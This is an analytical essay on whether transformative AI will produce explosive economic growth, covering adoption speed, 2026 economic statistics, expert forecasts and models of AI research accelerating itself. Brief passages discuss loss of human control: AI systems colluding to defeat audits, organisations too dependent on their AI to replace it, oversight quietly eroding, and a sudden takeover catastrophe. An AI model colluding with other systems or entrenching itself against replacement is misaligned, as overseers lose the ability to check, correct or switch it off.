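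*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, supports the worry about buyers. It argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment. Consumer markets would shrink relative to the economy, and so would the profits that reward AI innovation. Governments could counter this by giving people money to spend, though whether they would is a political question. Countries in an arms race might also keep building regardless of consumers, as Binder expects.

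The gains from automating research could also vary by field. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), the economist Ben Jones and co-authors estimate that AI able to do all non-physical research work could raise output as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where laboratory work would limit output.

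Moll and Imas slightly overstate their case when they say that all five assumptions must hold. In Binder's model, the economy doubles in about a year with no new technology beyond AI and robots, so faster research isn't strictly necessary. The other four assumptions are harder to do without. A few years of heavy resistance to automation, or a collapse in spending, would be enough to keep growth in single digits.

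Moll has put money on this question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet agreed on X in August, in which Will MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At those stakes, the bet breaks even if fast growth has a 20% chance. MacAskill's side wins if real American GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more before. Measuring from the peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure must include only human beings, even if official statistics change by then.

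The stakes have since grown. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that by November Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had taken MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson had taken Moll's.

The bet is a good test only of near-term explosive growth. If growth averaged 12% a year from 2028 to 2033, the essay would be badly wrong, but Moll would still win. The bet also leaves out the years after 2033, which most of the disagreement is about.

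### When firms reorganise

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) offers a reason why change might come suddenly after a long wait. It argues that AI should be compared with organisations, because they do most of the economy's work. In its worked example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. The example assumes σ = 0.5, so weakness at one task lowers overall performance sharply, and either person alone has an effective skill of only 1.8. A team with an equal mix of the two averages 5 at each task and has an effective skill of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would therefore beat either person working alone but lose to the team.

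In one model, competence at tasks is separate from coordination, the ability to work well in a group. In the model's example, output per worker peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, where *c* is the average coordination score. Human coders and writers score 0.75, which makes six people the best size. A score of 0.95 raises the best size to 34, and 0.99 to 174. At 1 or above, there is no best size, because every added worker makes the others more productive. If AI agents reached that threshold, firms made up mostly of AI could grow enormous and quickly drive out human firms.

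The numbers are made up to show the mechanism, and Imas and his co-authors stress that their scenarios aren't forecasts. It's unclear whether AI agents are anywhere near the threshold. They cite 2025 experiments in which teams of AI agents failed at between 41% and 87% of their tasks, and in which adding agents made planning worse. OpenAI researchers report that even in huge deployments working on open mathematical problems, agents tended to drift into working separately instead of dividing the work.

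This could explain why AI has become so capable with so little effect on the economy. It also makes that small effect less reassuring, because in this model the economy can change little while AI gets better at individual tasks, then change abruptly when AI agents learn to work together. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure.

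## How quickly would firms and governments adopt it?

The premise that capability converts quickly into power assumes that people would put capable AI to work quickly. Power stations take years to build, and hospitals, courts and ministries can take just as long to change how they work. The best-known case that institutions would keep the conversion slow is *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), written by the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even major technologies as "normal", and they expect people to take decades to adopt AI, as they did with electricity, and to stay in control of it.

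### Four stages, four speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a theory of how innovations spread. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Diffusion, the spread of the technology into use, begins with individuals learning to use the products and continues as organisations and laws change around them. The table follows Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, from a talk at the World Bank.

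| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps professionals | Unreliability, and the last steps to a working product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time, safety |
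| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and social norms |

A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. The later stages slow one another down, because developers learn what to fix by watching people use the product. As self-driving cars improved, they could drive in more realistic conditions, which gave their developers better data for the next improvement. This took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last, whereas AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this process in every industry, and sometimes in every firm.

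Reliability is one limit that benchmarks miss. If an AI agent with 70% accuracy handles the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, a firm can safely give it those tasks. If it instead fails unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, someone has to check all its work. Researchers at Princeton tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that accuracy rose sharply in that time, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

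Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their account only slightly. In April 2025 they wrote that it would apply however fast AI methods improved. In a footnote to their September guide, they admitted that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. In July 2026 Narayanan moved that condition into his opening summary, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs. He still thinks that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He even accepts that AGI has already arrived in one sense, because he thinks today's models could do most economically valuable work once people remove the barriers around them, though he says removing those barriers might take a couple of decades.

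Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan again wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change would limit the pace of adoption more than AI's capabilities would. They also expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their forecast of slow change therefore does not depend on AI staying weak, and the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 don't refute it.

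### Forty years of electric motors

Those who expect slow adoption cite electrification as their main precedent. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did not show up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which cites the economic historian Paul David.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine, so machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Many owners who switched to electricity simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then place machines in the order of the work, spread them across a single floor, and stop one without stopping the others. Firms had to experiment to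 find the best arrangements, and they had to hire and train people differently because workers now had more autonomy. American factory productivity rose rapidly in the 1920s.

Some of this delay came from having to build power stations and lay cables, and from owners' reluctance to abandon old factories that still worked. AI faces less of this, because it reaches people through computers and phones they already have. The rest came from working out how to reorganise, which firms adopting AI also have to do. It is hard to say how much of the 40 years each cause accounts for, so electrification is good evidence that AI's benefits will lag behind its abilities, but weaker evidence that the lag will last for decades. It is also evidence that growth can speed up sharply once enough firms have reorganised.

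Reorganising also distorts productivity statistics. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning how the firm works. Measured output falls to 90, so productivity appears to drop by 10%, although the redesign is valuable. If it then raises output per worker by 30% and all 100 return to production, output rises to 130, and measured productivity jumps by 44% in a year when the true improvement is 30%. Official figures therefore understate progress while firms invest in changes that statisticians don't count, and overstate it when those changes pay off.

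The J-curve explains why productivity figures could be weak even when a technology is about to transform the economy, but a technology that was never going to help would produce the same weak figures at first. Heavy spending by firms on reorganisation is better evidence of a coming transformation, and firms in some industries are spending heavily.

### The people who have to say yes

In fields where mistakes are dangerous, caution is often justified. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. That information was in the test data, but a doctor who needs a warning hasn't prescribed the drugs yet.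 Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Most use decades-old statistical methods, partly because simple methods are easier to check.

Legal services face different obstacles, and Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) identify three in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. Licensing rules allow only lawyers to practise law, which may keep AI legal advice from the public. Opposing sides in a lawsuit can both use AI to produce more work, leaving neither better off. Judges also still have to read the filings and decide the cases.

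Habit slows adoption even when no rule does. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* draws on interviews with organisations that help firms adopt AI. These organisations say managers are often unsure whether AI will pay for itself and struggle to see which of their problems it could solve. Managers also tend to underestimate how much of the firm would have to change.

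Governments can be slower still. Air traffic control runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the consequences of not modernising it have become obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to show that reforming an institution is less predictable than teaching people to use a product, because people usually learn in time while an institution can go unreformed for decades.

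### Testing the replies in medicine, law and software

AI needs much less new equipment than electricity did, which is a reason to expect it to spread much faster. But evidence from medicine suggests that access is only part of the problem. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are out of date because doctors now have much better systems, but malpractice law and professional codes still apply. "AI as Normal Technology" concedes that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

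They may be conceding too little, judging by another of their own examples. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 arrived with software that chose the model automatically, so people didn't need to change their habits. Developers may be able to remove other obstacles centrally, though they can't change malpractice law with a product update.

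Another reply is that slow firms don't need to change if new ones can replace them. Law offers some support. *The scrambled competitive map* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026) describes a firm called Covenant, which has six lawyers and reviews investment-fund agreements for about 90% less than the traditional price. Most American states don't let non-lawyers own law firms, but Britain does, and the software company Carta entered the business by buying a British firm.

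Established law firms are nevertheless thriving. Profits per lawyer at the 100 largest American firms have risen by nearly 54% since 2019, and about 90% of spending on legal work is still billed by the hour. Britain removed almost all its limits on outside ownership of law firms more than a decade ago, with little effect on the top firms. This suggests that both reputation and regulation protect them, although for most of that decade newcomers lacked AI as capable as today's. Clients may be the larger threat. In one survey, 85% of corporate legal departments had dedicated AI staff or committees, and the share expecting to spend more on outside lawyers had fallen from 58% to 37%.

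Competition pushes firms to invest. Kirkland & Ellis, the world's highest-grossing law firm, is reportedly spending about $500 million over several years on its own AI, and has 180 technologists learning how 250 of its lawyers work. This is the kind of reorganisation the J-curve describes. But competition may speed up spending more than results. When lawyers began exchanging evidence digitally, costs didn't fall, because each side used the volume of documents to burden the other. Two firms with excellent AI could likewise file ten times as many pages and wait just as long for a verdict. Competition should speed up results more in industries where customers can choose the faster or cheaper supplier.

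The most important reply is that capable AI could do the work of adoption itself, by interviewing employees, redesigning procedures, writing the software and training the staff. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, says he has yet to hear why AI couldn't do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. He argues that if people record themselves doing a job, developers can train the next model on the recordings.

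Software development is the best place to test this, because programmers took up AI agents early. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something that a person can take responsibility for. He estimates that writing the code is perhaps a third of the work. If AI made that third instant and changed nothing else, a programmer would get 1.5 times as much done. If it also halved the time the other two-thirds take, the programmer would get 3 times as much done. As of July, Narayanan thought that AI was not shrinking the other two parts, and that they were arguably growing.

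AI companies seem to agree that adoption still needs people. In 2026 they set up joint ventures worth billions of dollars with investors and consulting firms to deploy AI in other organisations. OpenAI has also sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers. This is good evidence about current systems but weak evidence about general superhuman AI, which by definition would outperform these consultants and engineers. Some steps would remain slow because the law requires a human signature or a court ruling, but only for as long as people wanted to keep those requirements.

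So the case for slow adoption is strong for AI like today's but weakens as AI approaches superintelligence, which is the subject of the argument for an extreme future. Even with superintelligence, a delay of several years seems likely in hospitals and courts, where the people who can refuse to adopt it have good reasons to do so.

### Would institutions still be in charge?

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that people and organisations would remain in control once AI had spread. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its surroundings, and think society can keep very capable systems from gaining too much power. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who directs a machine that does all the lifting.

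The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Unlike an electric motor, AI can give a factory owner business advice. A crane operator can see whether the load has landed in the right place, but a manager may be unable to tell whether a plan from a much better strategist is sound. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives who could leave most of their big decisions to AI. They would keep the right to overrule it but might rarely know when they should.

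People often govern experts who know more than they do. Shareholders dismiss executives and voters remove ministers without fully understanding their work. They rely on audits, rival experts, courts and the threat of dismissal. These methods might work on AI if separate systems reported honestly on one another and people could always switch them off. The methods would fail if the systems colluded, or if an organisation depended so heavily on its AI that nobody dared to replace it.

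Control could also erode without anyone deciding to give it up. Curl and colleagues say that the speed of judges and lawyers limits how fast legal work can go without sacrificing adequate oversight. But a firm that is losing clients to a faster rival has a reason to sacrifice it. Its lawyers might begin by skimming the AI's contracts and end by signing them unread. The firm would still have the same name, partners and offices, and would look normal to a visitor.

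In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments face a further problem. Attackers can use AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it, but defenders often can't. They describe an American government slowed by decades of accumulated veto points and procedure, and they consider schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Slow institutions would therefore delay many of AI's benefits and job losses without slowing attackers.

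## What do the data and expert forecasts of 2026 show?

The official statistics for 2026 look mostly like those of earlier years, as we would expect if firms and governments take years to put capable AI to work. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economy grew by about 1% between the two quarters, which would come to 4.3% if that pace continued for a year.

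Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, took the 4.3% figure as a sign that the economy had more momentum than people had realised. But growth almost stopped at the end of 2025, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis often revises its quarterly figures heavily as better data arrive. The table combines Brown's figure for late 2025 with the earlier releases on the bureau's *GDP Price Index* (2026) page.

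| Quarter | First estimate (annual rate) | Latest estimate | Revision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 1.4% | 0.2% | −1.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% | +0.5 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% | +0.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | +0.9 |

The latest estimates imply growth of about 2.3% over the whole year, up from the 2.1% implied by the first estimates. Neither figure would have seemed unusual ten years ago. The summer's pace may not last. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cites a running estimate from the Atlanta Federal Reserve that shows growth slowing to 2.9% in the fourth quarter.

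Some of this growth comes from building AI rather than using it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis attributes the third quarter's faster growth mainly to investment and government spending. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if its computers never make anyone more productive. Imported chips add much less, because statisticians count them as investment and then subtract them as imports.

### Output per hour

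Output per hour is a better guide to whether AI is helping people produce more. It rose 2.1% in American nonfarm businesses between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the quarter while hours grew only 0.1%. These figures came out before GDP was revised upward, so the next estimate will probably be higher.

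Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. As a result, output per hour is about 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier pace. AI can't account for all of that gain, because nearly half of the period had passed before ChatGPT came out. Growth has not clearly accelerated since then. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth over the year to the second quarter at 2.2%.

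In Britain, output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to official data reported in McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles's *Q3 2026*. Output grew 2.0% and hours worked fell 0.5%. This was a good year by recent British standards, since output per hour has risen 8.8% since 2019, or about 1.2% a year. But annual growth was 4.1% in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.6% in the next quarter, so one good reading means little. Britain's statisticians also changed their main method with this release. The older method recorded more hours of work and therefore slower productivity growth.

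### Jobs

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that unemployment still fell because many people stopped looking for work. The labour force has shrunk by a million in a year. One economist Rainey quotes called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job already has one.

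Either automation or a shrinking supply of workers would produce steady output growth with hardly any new jobs. Mass replacement of workers should also increase layoffs, but these were little changed in September, at 1.6 million. On the other hand, hourly wages rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. Falling real wages would be odd if employers were short of workers, so this is some evidence for automation.

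The evidence on particular groups of workers is also mixed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies from 2025 and 2026. One found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but the decline was no larger in firms that had adopted AI. A third found that employment in exposed American industries had lagged since late 2022 but wages there had not fallen.

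Surveys of how many firms use AI are of limited use because they count a company whose staff draft emails with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganised itself around AI agents. Only the second is likely to show up in productivity figures.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

The Remote Labor Index moved much faster than any of these statistics. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

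A short calculation shows why a rise this steep could leave national statistics almost unchanged. Suppose a firm has an AI attempt every project, pays someone to check the results, and gives the failures to a freelancer. If the freelancer costs 1 per project, checking costs *c* per project, and the AI costs almost nothing, the average project costs about *c* + (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of projects the AI gets right. The firm saves money only if *c* is less than *p*.

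If checking costs a fifth as much as doing the work, an AI that succeeds 2.5% of the time raises the average cost to 1.175 times the cost without AI, so a sensible firm wouldn't use it. An AI that succeeds 41.3% of the time lowers it to 0.787 times, a saving of 21%. Using the AI saves money only when it succeeds more than 20% of the time, so nearly half of the improvement between those two scores would not have changed what the firm did. On these numbers, the best agents passed 20% only in the second half of 2026, too late to affect much of the data above.

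The index measures self-contained work that a client has already specified. It doesn't cover deciding what work to do, or the reorganising that slowed earlier technologies. As in the weak-link models, those tasks could limit the gain from AI however high the score.

### What economists expected

The most thorough survey of expert opinion on AI and the American economy is a Chicago Fed working paper by Karger and colleagues, published in March 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with exceptional records and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year. That is above the 2.0% that governments and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run, but well within ordinary experience.

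The survey also described three possible states of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and can control robots in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%.

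The economists surveyed did not expect even the rapid scenario to transform the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the study, says the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in that case. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by then, as they last did in 1939.

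Economists forecast large changes, but ones with historical precedents. The typical economist's 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, and even 7% is far below the 30% that defines explosive growth. By contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. When it opened, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%, and nobody had solved the Navier–Stokes problem or proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics has since come close to the rapid scenario's description of research, about four years early, but robots are nowhere near what the scenario describes. Respondents had to choose the scenario that fitted best overall, so the figure would probably be above 14% in a survey today, though perhaps not far above.

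A higher chance of the rapid scenario would barely change the growth forecast. If growth is 3.5% in the rapid scenario and the overall forecast is 2.5%, growth in the other scenarios must average about 2.3%. This is approximate because it treats medians as averages. Raising the chance of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50% would lift the overall forecast only to 2.9%. Keeping the chance at 14% but raising growth in the rapid scenario to 10% would lift it to 3.4%.

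Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts disagreed about the economy's long-run future mostly because they expected very capable AI to affect it differently, and much less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. The AI breakthroughs of 2026 therefore can't settle most of the dispute.

Median forecasts also aren't strong evidence against two-peaked ones. Someone who thinks there is a 9% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050 can still give 2.5% as their median growth rate, and their 80% range can look ordinary too, because it leaves out the worst tenth of outcomes. In their written answers, some economists mentioned extinction, war and social collapse. Others pointed out that the United States might no longer exist, or that GDP might no longer mean much.

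### How much a calm year counts

Growth statistics detect large changes well but small ones poorly. Suppose annual growth typically strays about 1.5 percentage points from its trend, and the old trend is known exactly. The average of *n* years then has an uncertainty of 1.5/√*n* points. By the usual rule of thumb, a change of *d* points in the trend is detectable once it is twice that uncertainty, which takes (3/*d*)² years.

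| Change in the trend | Example | Years needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | Acemoglu's estimate of what AI adds | about 1,800 |
| 0.7 points | Rise in American productivity growth since 2019 | 18 |
| 1 point | Economists' rapid scenario compared with their overall forecast | 9 |
| 5 points | An early boom | 1 |

The 2026 data can rule out a boom that has already arrived, but they can't be used to distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from that of economists who expect AI to add a full percentage point to annual growth. They are even less useful for deciding between slow, harmless adoption and Yudkowsky's forecast of normal growth until a sudden end.

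Bayes' rule shows this in numbers. We multiply the probability of each view by how likely that view made the observation, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The starting probabilities below are only for illustration. The observation is one more year of ordinary growth, with everyone still alive.

| View | Starting probability | Chance of an ordinary year if the view is true | Probability afterwards |
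|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads slowly and people stay in control | 40% | 97% | 45.5% |
| Growth stays normal until a sudden catastrophe | 30% | 95% | 33.4% |
| AI causes an early, visible boom | 30% | 60% | 21.1% |

The calm year is evidence against the early boom. It raises the probability of both other views, including the one that ends in catastrophe, but barely changes the odds between them. Such a year is only about 1.02 times as probable on the slow view as on the other (a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.95). Someone who started with even odds between the two would need about 110 such years to reach odds of ten to one in favour of the slow view.

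That number depends on how much danger the second view implies for a given year. Yudkowsky could reasonably say that the risk is small while AI is too weak to take over, then rises sharply. If the chance of catastrophe on that view were 30% for a year spent alongside superintelligence, surviving the year would be much stronger evidence against it. The ratio would be 0.97/0.70, or about 1.4, and seven such years would bring it to about ten to one. Calm is weak evidence now mainly because the people who expect a sudden catastrophe didn't expect it this year.

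### Observations that would separate the views

A boom would show up in the productivity of the industries that automate first before it showed up in GDP. In software, Narayanan estimates that instant coding alone would make programmers only 1.5 times as productive. If their output per hour grew by 20% a year for five years, it would reach 2.5 times its starting level, and AI would have to be doing much of the rest of the job too. Customer service and clerical work could also show early gains. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter, which suggests that AI has had little effect in factories so far.

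Another useful measure would be the share of today's human-only tasks that still need a person, which could distinguish ordinary from explosive growth without waiting for GDP data. If that share fell at the historical pace of 1.7% a year in Jones and Tonetti's model, about 97 of 100 such tasks would remain after two years and 92 after five. At the 21% a year that explosive growth requires, 62 would remain after two years and 31 after five.

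The Remote Labor Index gives a rough version of this number for what AI *can* do. The share of projects beyond the best agent fell by 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%, in about a year. No official statistic gives the equivalent for what firms have AI do. If that number were falling nearly as fast, it would be strong evidence against the slow-adoption view, and if it had hardly moved, it would be strong evidence for it.

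Workers' share of American business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation could explain this, but the share has been falling since about 2000, so only a much steeper fall would be strong evidence of it. The labour force participation rate was 61.8% in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the official figures. That is 0.8 points below the 2025 figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's account, and economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario imply a similar fall of about 0.7 points a year to 2030. The match is probably a coincidence, because retirement and lower immigration also shrink the workforce, and unemployment is only 4.0%, while economists expected it to reach 6% in the rapid scenario. If participation kept falling at this pace while unemployment rose, coincidence would be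 a less likely explanation.

These measures would do little to distinguish slow adoption from a sudden end, because Yudkowsky also expects institutions to hold the economy back until AI can bypass them. The two views differ most about what happens inside AI companies, where AI could speed up its own development long before the effects appeared in national statistics.

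## Could AI research accelerate itself past these limits?

A company could speed up its AI research several times over without changing any national statistic. The work happens on computers, and the researchers build their own tools, so they don't have to wait for factories, patients or reluctant hospital managers. I. J. Good imagined machines that design better machines. The version of his idea that researchers now study most is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI finds better ways to train and run AI on existing chips, and each improvement speeds up the search for the next. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that this could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months.

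The debate over whether such a loop would run away predates the technology. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* framed it as a question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself. The computer scientist Edward Felten later used chess to argue that the returns are modest. For decades the speed of computers grew exponentially, while the ratings of the best chess programs rose in roughly a straight line, so each further hundred points took far more computing than the last. But every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in ratings is also an exponential rise in the odds, and whether the returns look modest depends on which of the two is measured.

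### Returns above and below one

Economists who model the loop mostly avoid this problem by measuring how much work AI software gets out of a chip. Software has doubled when the same hardware does twice as much work. Eth and Davidson's returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done in the field so far) doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the next doubling of cumulative effort takes a year. The doubling after that requires twice as much work, but by then software has improved by a factor of 2^*r*, so the AI researchers work that much faster. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before.

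| Round | Length in months, *r* = 1.2 | Software level, *r* = 1.2 | Length in months, *r* = 0.8 | Software level, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 2.3 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 5.3 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 28 | 18.2 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 64 | 20.9 | 16 |

At 1.2, each round is about 13% shorter than the last. The rounds add up to less than 93 months no matter how many there are, so on paper the software becomes infinitely good within eight years. At 0.8, each round is about 15% longer than the last, so progress slows but never stops. At exactly 1, software grows at a steady exponential rate.

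The 12 months assumed for the first round is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Eth and Davidson expect that, soon after AI can do the whole job, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If that cut the first round to one month, the five rounds at *r* = 0.8 would take under seven months and improve the software 16-fold, a very large jump even though the loop was fading.

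Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists 0.83 for computer chess (Felten's example), 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Of the three fields, only language models have a range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21.

### Capability and efficiency

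Karthik Tadepalli, who works at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks a single number is misleading because it treats all research effort as interchangeable. Enough first-year computer science students could then match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. He therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per chip on those tasks.

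In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks sooner, but the pace is still limited by the tasks people do, as in the weak-link models of the economy. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

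He calculates a return for each. For efficiency, he estimates that the computing power AI needs for a given task falls by about 60% a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithms, those rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives a return of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli starts from the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes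 46% of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to more computing.

On these figures, better software alone would shrink the share of AI research that only people can do by 69% a year. Jones and Tonetti's equivalent for the whole American economy since 1950 was 1.7% a year. Tadepalli calculates the return by dividing the logarithmic rate of shrinkage, 1.16, by the product of the growth in research effort, 0.86, and 1 − σ. With σ at 0.61, the return is 1.16/(0.86 × 0.39), or roughly 3.45.

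| | Best estimate of the return | 95% range | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, with inputs drawn at random from ranges that span the published evidence. Capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not in 37% of them, efficiency did but capability did not in 7%, and neither did in another 7%. Both improved fast enough in the remaining 49%, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. It mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency, where estimates of the rate of progress differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

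The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion that the model allows. AI that is better than any human at choosing what to research would make an explosion more likely, as would fully automated research, but the model counts the first only as an efficiency gain and excludes the second by assuming that people always keep some of the tasks. The data are also weak, because Tadepalli compares growth in staff since late 2022 with efficiency gains measured mostly between April 2024 and November 2025.

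### Experiments and training runs

Eth and Davidson see two serious obstacles: a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training a new generation of AI can take months. They answer that better software has historically reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs, so the obstacles might shrink as AI research accelerates.

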